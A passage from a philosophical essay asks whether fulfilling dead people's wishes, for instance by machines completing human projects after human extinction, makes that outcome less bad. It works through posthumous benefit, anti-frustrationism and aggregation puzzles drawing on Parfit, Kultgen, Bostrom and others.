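His other example closely resembles the machines' future. Suppose we have to choose which of two worlds will go on existing. In one, living beings get the experiences they want. In the other, everybody has died, but what they wanted has come about. A preference utilitarian who gives past preferences the same weight as present ones has to choose the world with nobody in it if the preferences of the dead are strong enough in total. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this counter-intuitive, and surely he is right.

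But his example compares an empty world with one full of living people, whereas nobody is alive in either the machines' future or extinction without a successor. The example is good evidence that the wishes of the dead should not outweigh those of the living. It doesn't show that dead people's wishes count for nothing when no living person is affected.

One version of "sometimes", on which past preferences count only when they don't compete with present ones, would give the defender of the successor this result. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects it because he accepts G. E. Moore's view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature. On that view, if fulfilling a wish is valuable in itself, it can't lose that value when a living person wants something else.

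A defender can accept Moore's view and say that fulfilling a past wish always has some value, but less than fulfilling an equally strong present one. If a living person objects, fulfilling the past wish still has that value, but the objection outweighs it. Rønnow-Rasmussen complains that nobody has justified such a discount. This is a fair complaint against a complete moral theory, but the claim that the machines' future is less bad still holds at any discount below 100 per cent.

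It is also doubtful that the age of the sister's preference is why Tom can ignore it. Suppose she had died still opposing the sale. Her opposition would also be in the past, but many people would think Tom had some reason to keep the house. In the original case, he can ignore her old preference because she gave it up. This explanation applies to past and present preferences alike, so a preference utilitarian can accept it without a special rule against past ones. Anyone else who thinks a person's life goes better when their ambitions succeed will need a similar explanation, since people change their ambitions too.

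### Giving up a wish and dying with it

Parfit argued that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. The dead don't care about anything, so his claim may seem to imply that it doesn't matter what happens to their desires. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper suspects that many of Parfit's readers, including Mark Vorobej (1998), think Parfit is committed to something like this reasoning. Luper replies that the argument is subtly equivocal and that Parfit can keep his claim without extending it to the dead. He also has doubts about Parfit's case for the original claim.

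The phrase "no longer care about" is ambiguous because it covers both Brandt's boy, who has outgrown roller coasters by age fifty, and the mathematician, who wanted the proof until she died. Parfit's claim is plausible for the boy, but that gives us no reason to extend it to the mathematician.

The machines would therefore have to find out what people wanted at the end of their lives. Suppose that at twenty the mathematician wrote a novel and wanted to publish it, but at thirty she reread it and changed her mind. Publishing the novel would do nothing for her and might even harm her reputation, while finishing the proof would fulfill a wish she never gave up. An archive would contain many wishes of both kinds, and the machines often couldn't tell them apart.

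Some people lose a wish before they die without ever deciding against it. For example, dementia might have taken away the mathematician's interest in the proof two years before her death. This seems closer to dying with the wish than to giving it up, because the illness removed the wish along with her ability to judge it. A wish that fades over forty busy years is harder to classify.

Tomasik thinks that many apparent changes of mind are really corrected predictions. A boy who wants to be a palaeontologist mostly wants a career he will enjoy, and expects to enjoy digging up dinosaurs. If he grows up and becomes something else, that doesn't frustrate his underlying desire for an enjoyable career.

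When people's values really change, Tomasik suggests counting "agent-moments", the moments at which somebody holds a preference, so that one held for a billion years counts for vastly more than an otherwise similar one held for a millisecond. The mathematician's wish for the proof would then count for more, because it lasted thirty years. But the problem with Tom's sister returns. If she opposed the sale for forty years and has favoured it for two, her old preference has far more agent-moments, and Tom should again overrule her. Tomasik admits that the proposal may be counterintuitive. It works better when it is used only to compare wishes that people never dropped.

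### What we owe the past

The same dispute has come up outside academic philosophy. Chen (2022), in *What we owe the past*, argues that we have ethical obligations to past people as well as future ones. He imagines a conservationist who leaves money for rainforests in her will. In 2100 her grandchildren read the will, laugh, and spend the money on wiping out almost every species except the cutest. Chen also thinks we owe something to our past selves, and he describes ignoring the values of one's younger self as a kind of murder. At seventeen he committed himself to attending Catholic mass every week, and at twenty-seven he still went, though his relationship with the church had become more complicated.

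This last claim is far too strong. A man of twenty-seven who stops going to mass because he no longer believes in God has changed his mind, as Tom's sister did, and has not killed anyone. The conservationist is the better example because she never changed her mind.

Some readers objected that the dead conservationist feels nothing, and that nothing done in 2100 can change how happy she was. Both points are true, but they count against Chen only if feelings are all that matter. A better objection is that the example is persuasive because we like rainforests. If she had left the money to keep the town's schools racially segregated, few people would criticise her grandchildren for spending it on something else. Many of our ancestors likewise wanted things that we are right to refuse them.

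Such wishes are easier to refuse once humanity is gone, because most of them require victims and there are none left. A few don't require victims. For example, a tyrant may have wanted his golden statue to stand forever, and the machines could maintain it for a million years. If a theory implies that this makes the outcome better, the theory is flawed. The defender of the successor can exclude wishes like the tyrant's or let the statue fall. Neglecting the statue leaves the tyrant no worse off than extinction without a successor would, so step 3 is still true.

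Human extinction also removes several other reasons for honouring the wishes of the dead. Chen's case rests partly on cooperation between generations, since people who respect past values encourage later generations to respect theirs, but after extinction there are no later generations. Tomasik discusses a case in which your dying grandfather whispers to you that he wants his fortune to go to his favourite grandson. Nobody else hears him, and if you keep quiet, you will inherit some of the money and can give it to charity. Tomasik first mentions practical reasons for speaking up, such as that lying usually does harm and that a society is better for respecting dying wishes. Neither reason applies to the machines, because there is no longer anyone to deceive or any society to benefit.

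The remaining view is that the grandfather's wish matters in itself. Tomasik leans towards this view but isn't sure. He wants his own preferences about the world carried out, and would think it wrong if they weren't. He thinks ethics is about other people, so he should take their preferences just as seriously. But this reasoning won't persuade people who don't mind what happens to their projects after they die.

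Perhaps the two sides only mean different things by "fulfilled". We can define a wish as fulfilled only if its holder is alive at the time, or drop that condition. Both concepts are consistent, so it may be a mistake to ask which is true. We should instead choose the one that best fits what we care about.

A comparison between time and space favours the broader concept. A woman in Leeds can want her brother in Australia to be well, and nobody thinks her absence from Australia keeps that wish from being fulfilled. If it can come true in a place where she is absent, it seems it can also come true at a time when she is absent. She cares even about things that happen to her brother that she will never hear about, so it doesn't matter that news can reach her from Australia but not from a time after her death.

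Under the narrower concept, a lot also depends on when a person ceases to exist, and that question may have no sharp answer. If each person is really a series of short-lived selves, the narrower concept implies that even a wish about next week can never be fulfilled.

These are good reasons to use the broader concept, but choosing a word can't make an outcome better. If everyone adopted the narrower definition, we could still ask whether it matters that what the mathematician wanted came about, and people would disagree about this as they do now.

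### The wish or the thing wished for

In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagree about what is good when people want the rainforest to survive and it does. Österberg defends the satisfaction interpretation, on which it is good that people's preferences are satisfied. Rabinowicz defends the object interpretation, on which the thing people prefer, here the rainforest's survival, is good because they prefer it.

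Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, a shorter article in Swedish, connects the two interpretations with two pictures of the ideal utilitarian. One is a benevolent spectator, who looks on from outside and can be glad that people get what they want without caring about rainforests herself. The other is a participant, who identifies with other people, adopts their preferences, and so comes to care about the rainforest. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) find the link between the participant and the object interpretation plausible, but they see no reason why a detached spectator should value satisfied preferences in particular, since someone who doesn't care about the things people want may not care whether people get them.

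Rabinowicz's best argument is about motivation. If he wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity, his goal is to understand it, and he may not care whether one of his desires has come true. He also finds it baffling that getting what we want could be the only thing of value if everything we want is worthless. These arguments apply to the mathematician, who spent thirty years thinking about her conjecture and probably never thought about whether her preferences were satisfied.

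The interpretations give different accounts of the machines' future. On the satisfaction interpretation, value lies in the combination of the mathematician's wish and the finished proof. The proof is missing in the plain ending, while in the machines' future both exist, but three hundred years apart. Concurrentists will say that they never combine, because the wish ended before the proof was finished. So on this interpretation, the successor adds value by finishing the proof only if concurrentism is false.

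The object interpretation avoids this problem because it places the value in the proof itself. Rabinowicz thinks that if we now prefer that the rainforest survive even in a situation where nobody cares about it, then its survival would be valuable in that situation, although it would satisfy no preference there. He borrows an analogy from Krister Bykvist. Convention fixes how long a metre is. If people had adopted a longer standard, they would have said that Rabinowicz's umbrella was shorter than a metre, but its length would have been the same. In the same way, our actual preferences fix what is valuable, and it stays valuable in situations where people have other preferences or none.

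Rabinowicz discusses possible situations rather than future times, but his point extends naturally to the future. If people's preferences can make a forest valuable in a world where nobody cares about it, they can presumably make a proof valuable in a century when nobody is left to care. McNaughton and Garrard accept that, on this interpretation, a world with no preferences to satisfy can be valuable. The proof's value then depends on whether people preferred that it exist even with nobody to read it. If the mathematician wanted it only for later mathematicians, it has no value on the object interpretation after they are gone.

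The object interpretation also changes which wishes matter. The recovery of Parfit's stranger could be good without being good *for Parfit*. Likewise, if enough people wanted intelligence to reach other stars, and wanted this for its own sake, settling a distant planet could be valuable even though it benefited none of them. The successor could therefore add value much more easily than under the success theory. But the preferences of people who wanted the planets left alone would count against settling them.

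Van Roojen (1996) doubts that the object interpretation is really a form of utilitarianism, since it can recommend things that don't improve anyone's welfare. McNaughton and Garrard agree, quoting Torbjörn Tännsjö, who calls it an objective list theory of value combined with a theory about where values come from. Rabinowicz replies that there is no sharp line between questions about what is valuable and questions about the nature of value. A defender of the successor needn't care about the label, but someone who relies on the object interpretation is no longer arguing that the machines' future is better because it is better for the dead, so their case no longer depends on the five-step argument.

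A similar disagreement, easily confused with this one, concerns what is good for a person. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, describes a man called Ronnie who wants to dance at a party. On one view, what is good for him is the dancing, and on the other, it is the combination of wanting to dance and dancing. Van Weelden prefers the first view, but points out that the two needn't differ on how well off Ronnie is. So the choice between them makes no difference to step 2, because if the machines' proof makes the mathematician better off on one view, it will normally do so on the other.

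### Less bad without being good

If satisfied preferences are good, it seems we could do a great deal of good by creating preferences that are easy to satisfy. Tomasik mentions giving everyone the extra preference that 2 + 2 = 4. Similarly, suppose a drug made the last generation long for the Moon to keep orbiting the Earth. The plain ending would then satisfy billions more preferences, but hardly anyone would think this made it a better future.

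Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues for anti-frustrationism, the view that frustrating a preference is bad but satisfying it is exactly as good as its never having existed, other things being equal. Tomasik quotes Fehige's slogan that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". The table compares anti-frustrationism with the view that fulfilment is good and frustration equally bad, using an invented strength of 10 for the mathematician's wish.

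| | Nobody ever wants the proof | She wants it and the machines finish it | She wants it and nobody finishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment is good and frustration bad | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Anti-frustrationism | 0 | 0 | −10 |

On either view, the machines' future ranks higher than the plain ending for this wish. On anti-frustrationism, that future contains nothing of positive value and ranks higher only because the machines have prevented something bad, which is enough for the weak claim. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a family of theories on which "positive value" is purely relational in this way, so calling something good means only that it helps avoid what is bad.

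Not all of these theories favour the successor. Under tranquilism, which concerns only what people experience, the two futures are equally bad. But under anti-frustrationism, as the Center for Reducing Suffering explains, a loss can be bad without anyone experiencing it. Frustrated preferences and ruined life projects can therefore be bad, on this view, for people who never learn of them.

Defenders of such views often compare preferences with promises. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make extra promises just so that we can keep them. *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities* applies the same idea to interests in general, arguing that they give us reasons to satisfy them but no reason to create them. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that such views give us reasons to avoid a life that goes badly, but never a reason to want a good life to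 exist for its own sake. Many people find this a gloomy way to think about having children. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* lists eight works that criticise Fehige's theory.

That objection is serious, but it doesn't affect the ranking here, because the mathematician and her wish already exist in both futures. Someone who thinks anti-frustrationism fails badly in the case of children can use the first row of the table and still rank the machines' future higher.

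Anti-frustrationism does change how good the successor could be. Tomasik imagines a lifeless universe of stars and desolate planets, where it seems to him that nothing matters. He then adds one organism, Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, and thinks it now matters whether the towers are built. Finally, he adds Dorothy, who wants to prevent domino towers twice as strongly as Chris wants to build them, and concludes that it is best to prevent them.

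The machines' future differs from the lifeless universe because it once contained people who cared about many things. It is closer to a universe where Chris dies with one domino left to place and a machine places it. Tomasik's example doesn't show whether placing that last domino makes the outcome better.

On anti-frustrationism, fulfilling Chris's wish does matter, because it prevents the wish from failing. But even a successor that fulfilled every wish anyone ever had would only bring the total value up to zero, the same as in a universe where nobody had ever lived. Someone who thinks human history was worth having will find this hard to accept, whatever they think of the successor.

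Anti-frustrationism also suggests an easier alternative to building a successor. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke observes that we can satisfy preferences by changing the facts to fit them or by changing the preferences to fit the facts, and argues that in some cases changing the preferences seems right. If a persuasive speaker talked the last generation out of its hopes for the distant future, those hopes could no longer be frustrated, and the successor would have less to do. But earlier generations can no longer change their minds, so changing the facts is the only way to fulfil their wishes.

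## How much the fulfilled wishes of the dead could add

Even if the machines make human extinction less bad by fulfilling more wishes, the difference may be too small to matter. To find out, we need a way to add up what the machines do for everyone who ever lived.

### Adding up the wishes

Take all the wishes that bear on how well their holders' lives went. Let s(p, w) be the strength of person p's wish w. Let M(p, w) be how far that wish comes true in the machines' future and N(p, w) how far it comes true in the plain ending, from 0 if it fails completely to 1 if it comes true completely. The difference between the two futures is

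D = Σₚ Σ_w s(p, w) × [M(p, w) − N(p, w)].

We multiply the strength of each wish by the difference the machines make to it, then add up the results for everyone's wishes. Here is the sum for six people, using invented strengths. One unit is a hundredth of the value of a decent human life.

| Wish | Strength | Machines' future | Plain ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematician wants her half-finished proof completed | 3 | 1 | 0 | +3 |
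| A lexicographer wants his dictionary finished according to his plan | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| A sculptor wants a half-carved block of marble to become a horse | 2 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Her partner wants the same block to become a lion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A songwriter wants people to enjoy her songs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kafka wants his manuscripts destroyed | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The total is +4. The lexicographer gets only half of what he wanted because the machines ignored half of his plan. The sculptors' wishes conflict, so the machines carved the horse, which one sculptor wanted more than the other wanted the lion. The songwriter gets nothing in either future. The machines made one plain mistake, which was to preserve Kafka's manuscripts, and if they had deleted them the total would have been +6. (Someone who thinks a frustrated wish is as bad as a fulfilled one is good should score failure as −1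 and double all these differences, but the machines' future still comes out ahead.)

To apply the formula to everybody, we need to know how many people have ever lived. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, of whom about 8 billion were alive that year. This is partly guesswork, since no demographic data exist for more than 99% of human history. *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a post on the personal website Random Lives, estimates 66 billion, with a likely range of 55 to 82 billion. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about life expectancy. The Population Reference Bureau assumes an average of only about ten years for most of history, which requires a very large number of births to sustain the species. Random Lives found no documented population whose life expectancy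 stayed that low for long, and assumes 24 years for farming peoples. The lower estimate seems better supported to me.

Perhaps half of all children used to die before they were five, and they left no unfinished work. Excluding them leaves roughly 33 billion people. Suppose one in a hundred of those left something the machines could complete, and that these people gain an average of 1 unit each, as the six people in the table would if the machines respected Kafka's wish. D is then about 330 million units, or the value of 3.3 million decent lives.

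If 8 billion people each lost 40 units by dying early from the disease, they lost 320 billion units in total, about a thousand times as much as the machines add. That total leaves out all the later generations who would have had good lives.

The result depends much more on which wishes count than on how many people there have been. The unrestricted theory counts any wish about the distant future, and nearly everybody who lived past early childhood probably had one. If the machines added 1 unit for each of those people, D would be a hundred times larger. By comparison, the two population estimates differ by less than a factor of two.

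### Why the sum has a ceiling, and what removes it

D cannot exceed the combined strength of the wishes people had. For the six people in the table, the most that a successor without consciousness could add is 7, made up of 3 for the proof, 2 for the dictionary and 2 for the horse. It would reach that total when it finished the last of these jobs. Another billion years of work would add nothing, because there would be no new people with wishes for it to fulfil.

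This assumes that each wish counts once, but some wishes seem to come true repeatedly. Suppose a clockmaker wanted his best clock to keep good time whenever anybody wound it. If each winding counts as a separate fulfilment, worth a tiny amount s, then n windings are worth n × s, and n can grow for as long as there are machines to wind the clock.

Kultgen thinks that this kind of repetition gives us reason to reject the idea of posthumous harm altogether. He imagines Rosa, who achieves all her goals and dies contented at a hundred. Her one remaining wish, a weak one, is that anyone who speaks of her after her death will say only good things. Almost everyone forgets her, but her neighbours decide that she was the Antichrist and found a cult that speaks ill of her every day for thousands of years.

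If each day's slander harms Rosa a little, the harms eventually outweigh everything good in her life. Suppose her life was worth 200 units, twice as much as a decent one, and each day of slander takes away a thousandth of a unit. After about 550 years her total falls below zero, and it becomes true that this happy woman's life was not worth living. Kultgen calls this Posthumous Repugnancy, after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with very good lives. Dating the harm to the time when Rosa had the wish gives an equally strange result, because her life then stops being worth living as soon as she forms a weak wish about what people will say.

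An obvious reply is that the cult can frustrate Rosa's wish only once. After the first slander, it is no longer true that people say only good things about her, and further slander cannot make it less true.

Kultgen answers with the case of Michael and Dwight, who spend five years wanting their partners to be faithful, and want it equally strongly. Michael's partner kisses somebody else once. Dwight's partner has a passionate affair that lasts for years and is unfaithful fifty times. Neither man finds out or feels any effects. If unfelt harm is possible, Dwight has surely suffered more of it than Michael. Perhaps his wish failed fifty times, or failed once but to a greater degree, or he had many similar wishes that failed one by one. Kultgen argues that Rosa's case works on any of these explanations, since we can say that the slanders frustrated one wish repeatedly, frustrated it more and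 more, or frustrated many wishes.

This works less well for degrees. Wishes can fail to different degrees, but none can fail more than totally. In the formula, Michael's wish might score 0.9 and Dwight's 0.1, but no wish can score less than 0. Their case shows that more harm may be possible after one betrayal, but not that the harm can grow without limit.

### Fear, suicide and clockwork

Someone might accept that Rosa's life was not worth living, just as many philosophers accept Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Kultgen replies that those philosophers accept it because it follows from claims that seem even harder to deny, such as that adding a life worth living doesn't make the world worse. The claim that people can be harmed after death is already controversial, so it is much easier to give up.

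He also describes what we would have to believe if small harms after death could add up to make a life not worth living. Suppose Will has had a wonderful life and has a few hours left. It seems he could not reasonably fear that harms after his death will have that effect, although a thirty-year-old could reasonably fear that the next seventy years will go that badly. Or suppose that someone tells Rosa about the cult on her thirtieth birthday and says she can escape it only by killing herself that day. Suicide might be reasonable for someone about to face decades of torture, but it would be absurd for Rosa to give up seventy happy years because of what strangers would say after her death.

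The suicide case is weaker than it looks, because Rosa has an easier alternative. If giving up a wish cancels it, as it seems to for the boy and his roller coaster, she only has to stop caring what a cult will say about her. Still, it would be very odd if dropping a weak wish were the most important thing she ever did for herself, and Kultgen is right that anyone who believes in posthumous harm needs to address this oddity.

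The same arithmetic produces an equally odd result for benefits. Heathwood says that posthumous harm and posthumous benefit are presumably either both possible or both impossible. Suppose the clockmaker was lonely and in constant pain, and his life was worth −100. After his death the machines wind his clock every morning, it keeps good time, and each morning adds a thousandth of a unit. His total reaches zero after 274 years and passes 365,000 after a million years, which makes his life better than three and a half thousand decent lives put together.

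This view is implausible because it would mean that the best way to make up for a life of pain is to set up a machine that winds a clock.

The result is even worse if the clockmaker wanted his clock to be running every day. If each day counted separately, his wish would be frustrated again every day in the plain ending, for as long as time lasts, and his life would get worse without limit. The successor would then be enormously valuable even to an anti-frustrationist, but only because every stopped clock on the empty planet would otherwise keep making its maker's life worse.

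### Van Gogh's success

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, uses real lives that resemble Vin Gough's to argue that events after people's deaths cannot benefit them. Vincent van Gogh, Emily Dickinson and the singer Nick Drake all led unhappy lives and became hugely successful after they died. Bramble thinks that if posthumous events could be good for people, success on this scale would mean that their lives were not so unfortunate after all, which is hard to believe.

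Bramble sees one way to resist this, by claiming that posthumous benefits are always slight, but he can't think of a principled reason why they should be.

Counting each wish once gives part of a reason. Van Gogh wanted people to appreciate his paintings, and the strength of that wish limits how much fulfilling it could benefit him. The millionth museum visitor may not give him anything he wanted that the first thousand admirers hadn't already given him. His posthumous success might then be worth 20 units to him. That is a sizeable benefit, but a life that rises from −60 to −40 is still a very unhappy one. Bramble's argument is strong only if the benefit grows with the number of admirers.

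Kultgen also points out that Van Gogh and the others may mainly have wanted success while they were alive. If so, fame after death gave them little of what they wanted. He doesn't think this reply succeeds in the end, and it doesn't apply to Rosa anyway, because her wish is explicitly about what people say once she is dead.

### Four attempts to stop the adding

Defenders of posthumous benefit need to explain why tiny effects don't add up to outweigh a whole life. Kultgen considers four explanations and rejects them all.

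One is lexical priority, the view that no amount of one kind of value can outweigh any amount of another. Parfit thought that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternity in which the only good things were muzak and potatoes. Similarly, perhaps no amount of posthumous harm can outweigh what happens to people while they are alive. Kultgen objects that this makes posthumous harm trivial. Sparing someone the slightest drop from perfect euphoria would be better for them than preventing an infinite series of the worst things that could happen after their death. It would then be hard to explain why anyone should take the trouble to sign a will. But believers in posthumous harm started from the thought that a man whose friends secretly betray him suffers a *serious* misfortune.

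Lexical priority does look hopeless as a general theory. But it leaves the weak claim untouched, because people's lives up to the last day are identical in both futures, so the fulfilled wishes would break the tie in favour of the future with the machines. That future would then be only trivially better, though, and not worth even a single headache to bring about.

Posthumous and ordinary harms might instead be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for comparing them. Kultgen replies that if posthumous harms make a life worse at all, they still add up with one another and could still make the life not worth living. This reply is too quick, because if the two kinds of harm really can't be compared, we can't say whether the slanders outweigh Rosa's happy century. But then we also can't say how much good the machines did compared with anything that happened to people while they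 were alive, and the last generation would need to know this before spending anything on the machines.

Boonin rejects both lexical priority and incommensurability. He proposes that we weigh felt and unfelt harms by how much the person wants to avoid each. If someone wants to avoid a secret slander twice as much as a particular toothache, the slander is twice as bad for them. Kultgen thinks this is sensible but no help, because it lets us add up the harms again.

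Boonin's method gives very different results depending on what we ask the person. Suppose Rosa would accept one second of toothache to prevent one day of slander. If we add up her answers for each day, she should accept more than eleven years of toothache to prevent a million years of daily slander, but she would almost certainly refuse. If we ask her instead about the whole million years, she might accept an afternoon of toothache. The second answer seems a much better guide to how much she cares. To use the first result, we would have to explain why her answer about one day should overrule her answer about all of them.

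That leaves two ways to limit the sum directly. Each repetition might count for less than the one before, or the harm might stop at some point.

Giving each later slander less weight limits the total harm only if the weight falls fast enough. If each slander counts for 1% less than the previous one, infinitely many are only a hundred times as bad as the first, a loss of a tenth of a unit for Rosa. If the second slander counts for half as much as the first, the third for a third as much, and so on, the total has no limit, though a million years of daily slander would be only about twenty times as bad as the first slander.

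Kultgen's objection applies to any such rule and also to a fixed limit. If two slanders were exactly alike except that one came earlier, we could know everything else about them and, on these views, still not know which was worse for Rosa, or whether the later one harmed her at all. With a fixed limit, the twentieth time Dwight's partner cheated might have been very bad for him and the twenty-first not bad at all. Kultgen also describes a travelling salesman who moves to a new region every three months for thirty years, followed by an old enemy who secretly slanders him in each new place. If the first slander harmed him, it is hard to see why the hundredth would harm him any less.

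The salesman's case differs from the clockmaker's because he wants his new friends in each region to think well of him, and each slander ruins his reputation with a new group of people. A better comparison for the clock is a man who wants his garden wall to stay white. While he is abroad, vandals throw a tin of black paint at it every night. The five-hundredth tin does less damage than the first, though the tins are identical, because he wanted a white wall and by then hardly any white is left.

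This reply doesn't cover every wish. If Rosa cared separately about what each new generation of the cult thought of her, as the salesman cares about each region, then each generation would frustrate another of her wishes. Few people have such wishes about strangers who will live thousands of years after them, but Kultgen can stipulate that Rosa does. We would then have to either accept a strange result about someone with very unusual wishes or stop judging lives by adding up wishes.

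### Judging the whole life at once

Parfit had his own reasons not to add up every fulfilled desire. He distinguished summative theories, which add up all of a person's desires about their life, from global theories, which count only those about the life as a whole or a large part of it.

Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is unpleasant only if it goes unfulfilled for an hour, the injection gives no pleasure, and you will always have plenty of the drug. On a summative theory he is doing you a favour, because fulfilling a very strong desire every morning for the rest of your life will easily outweigh your regret at being an addict. Almost nobody would agree that this makes your life better. On a global theory the offer is bad for you. You prefer not to be an addict,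 and since you have already taken the morning desires into account in that preference, they don't count separately.

The clockmaker's mornings are a lot like the addict's. In both cases a long series of small successes adds up to a large number, although nobody looking at the life as a whole would think it had gone well. On a global theory the formula becomes

D = Σₚ [Gₚ(M) − Gₚ(N)],

where Gₚ is how much person p would favour having their actual life followed by each future. There is now only one comparison for each person, however many clocks the machines wind. Rosa would surely prefer her happy century, followed by a cult, to an ordinary life that nobody slandered. The clockmaker would prefer a life without pain to his own life followed by any amount of good timekeeping. Both cases then come out as they should.

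The global theory still allows posthumous benefit. If the mathematician had to choose between two lives that were identical except that somebody completed her proof after one of them, she would choose that one, and she might care a good deal about the difference. Most people would care less about what happens to their unfinished work once they compared it with their health, marriages and children. So posthumous benefit again has a ceiling, and for most people it is probably lower than the total strength of their separate wishes.

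There are exceptions, such as Achilles, who chose to die young and be famous forever rather than live long in obscurity. A global theory has to count that preference. Applying the theory also means working out preferences that most of the dead never formed, since hardly anybody has compared two versions of their own life that differ only in what machines do after they die. Parfit allows theories of this kind to count preferences that people would have had, but for most of the 33 billion, we could only guess at these.

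### Whether a wish gains weight with time

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom defends an idea like Tomasik's, that a wish counts for more the longer somebody holds it. He assumes for the sake of argument that fulfilling desires is good, even if the people who had them never find out.

In his main example, Alice and Bob live for two hours, and after they die somebody paints a wall a single colour. Alice wants it to be yellow for her whole life. Bob wants it to be blue for the first hour and green for the second. All three desires are equally strong. If it doesn't matter how long a desire lasts, then yellow, blue and green are equally good choices, because each fulfils one desire and frustrates two. But yellow would give Alice what she wanted for her whole life, while blue or green would give Bob what he wanted for only half of his. Treating the colours as equally good would therefore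 give Bob more weight than Alice merely because he changed his mind.

Bostrom concludes that a desire's weight is proportional to how long the person has it, other things being equal. He divides each life into one-minute segments and gives every segment the same weight. Alice wants yellow for 120 minutes, while Bob wants blue for 60 and green for 60. If a third person shared Bob's desires, yellow, blue and green would tie at 120 minutes each.

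The example supports less than this. We could instead give each person a fixed total weight and divide it among their desires according to how much of their life each one took up, a possibility Bostrom mentions in a note. Yellow would still win, since Alice would put all of her weight on it and Bob would split his. But someone who wanted something throughout an eighty-year life would then count for no more than someone who wanted something throughout a forty-year life. The example doesn't favor either rule, because Alice and Bob live equally long.

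If Bostrom's rule is right, the mathematician's wish stops gaining weight when she dies, if not before, so the three-hundred-year wait for the machines can't push it above the ceiling. Bostrom thinks that only subjective time counts, meaning time during which the person has experiences. Otherwise, someone could acquire a strong claim to be king by wanting the crown and then sleeping dreamlessly for thousands of years. The same reasoning must apply to the time after a person dies.

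Bostrom is also inclined to think that a desire counts only while somebody is consciously having it. The mathematician might have thought about her proof for an hour a day for thirty years, while the boy spent one hour after a Moon landing hoping that people would reach the stars. If their wishes were equally intense, hers would count nearly eleven thousand times as much as his. This would drastically reduce the value of fulfilling passing hopes, even on the unrestricted theory.

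Parfit thought that the success theory could make the value of past desires depend on how long people had them, and that this might be a weakness. Bostrom's example of Simbad shows the difficulty. Simbad, a sailor, always wanted a burial at sea but decided in his last week that he would rather lie beside his wife. Bostrom offers several reasons to respect the later wish. It may be better informed, or Simbad may all along have wanted whatever ending best suited his life. If no such reason applies, Bostrom accepts that we should bury Simbad at sea. This seems wrong to me, for the same reason that Tom's sister's former wish doesn't require him to keep the house.

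### When the dead outnumber the living

The Population Reference Bureau's figures imply about fourteen dead people for every living one. Random Lives gives a lower estimate of seven. If the wishes of the dead count equally with ours, it seems that they would outweigh ours whenever the two conflict. Most of our ancestors would have been appalled by divorce, religious tolerance or women in parliament, and a theory on which their disapproval makes these things wrong is not worth holding. Rønnow-Rasmussen's empty world is the extreme version of this worry, because it could outrank a world full of living people if the dead had wanted enough.

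The success theory removes most of the problem. A medieval bishop's wish that people in the twenty-first century go to church is about their lives, not his. On this theory, ignoring it leaves him no worse off, unless he had worked to bring it about. Even then, he wanted it partly because he thought it would save their souls, and a wish that rests on a mistake has a weaker claim on us. The dead also disagreed with one another, so many of their wishes cancel out, and they had no views on most modern decisions.

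We could also give the wishes of the dead less weight. If all the dead wanted one thing and all the living wanted the opposite equally strongly, the wishes of the living would prevail only if each dead person's wish counted for less than a fourteenth of a living person's. But it is hard to say why a wish should count for less just because it is in the past. Bostrom points out that, according to special relativity, whether a distant event is in the past can depend on how fast one is moving. If past wishes counted for less, somebody could therefore escape obligations by travelling fast enough.

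A better reason to favour the living, and one that doesn't depend on dates, is that a failed wish usually also brings a living person disappointment and inconvenience, while the dead suffer only the failure. Someone who gives weight to both feelings and wishes can therefore favour the living in most conflicts without discounting anybody's wishes.

The most radical reply is that the wishes of the dead have no weight of their own. A commenter on Chen's essay thinks our reasons to respect past people's preferences are mainly practical, such as the benefits to society. This reply would stop the dead from dominating the living, but it would also reduce D to zero, because those reasons would disappear with humanity.

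Once humanity is gone, the wishes of the dead no longer compete with the interests of the living, but they do compete with those of the last generation, which has to decide how much to devote to preparing the machines. On the invented figures above, the machines add 330 million units for the dead. Shared among 8 billion living people, that equals about twelve days of a decent eighty-year life for each of them. If building the successor took more than that from each person, the living would lose more than the dead gained. If the wishes of the dead counted for a fourteenth as much, the gain would equal less than one day per person. If every winding of the clock counted separately, the last generation ought to spend all its remaining time building machines to wind it.

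## Sacrifice, unfinished projects and duties to the dead

Finishing the mathematician's proof might matter on her account even if it does nothing for her, either because Epicurus was right or because her wish has no bearing on how well her life went. If a friend lends you money and then dies, you ought to repay her estate whether or not this does her any good. Some philosophers think that past people give us similar reasons to care about what happens in the distant future. But these philosophers mostly had the survival of humanity in mind, so we can't assume that these reasons also favour a civilization of machines that feel nothing.

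### Wasting a sacrifice

On some views, if everyone alive agreed to let humanity end, they would wrong no one, because they would all have consented and the people who would otherwise have been born would never exist. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), reply that the decision would wrong our forebears, because many of them gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

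Their main example is a liver transplant. Jeff is dying through no fault of his own, and a stranger with no duty to help gives him part of his liver, which shortens the stranger's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged the stranger as well as ruined himself.

Kaczmarek and Beard explain this with a principle they call the Unfinished Business Account. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that duty doesn't require, and reasonably judges that it will enable a beneficiary to achieve a greater good. Failing to promote that good then wrongs her, even if it leaves her no worse off. Portmore, by contrast, thinks that a redeemed sacrifice makes the person's own life better.

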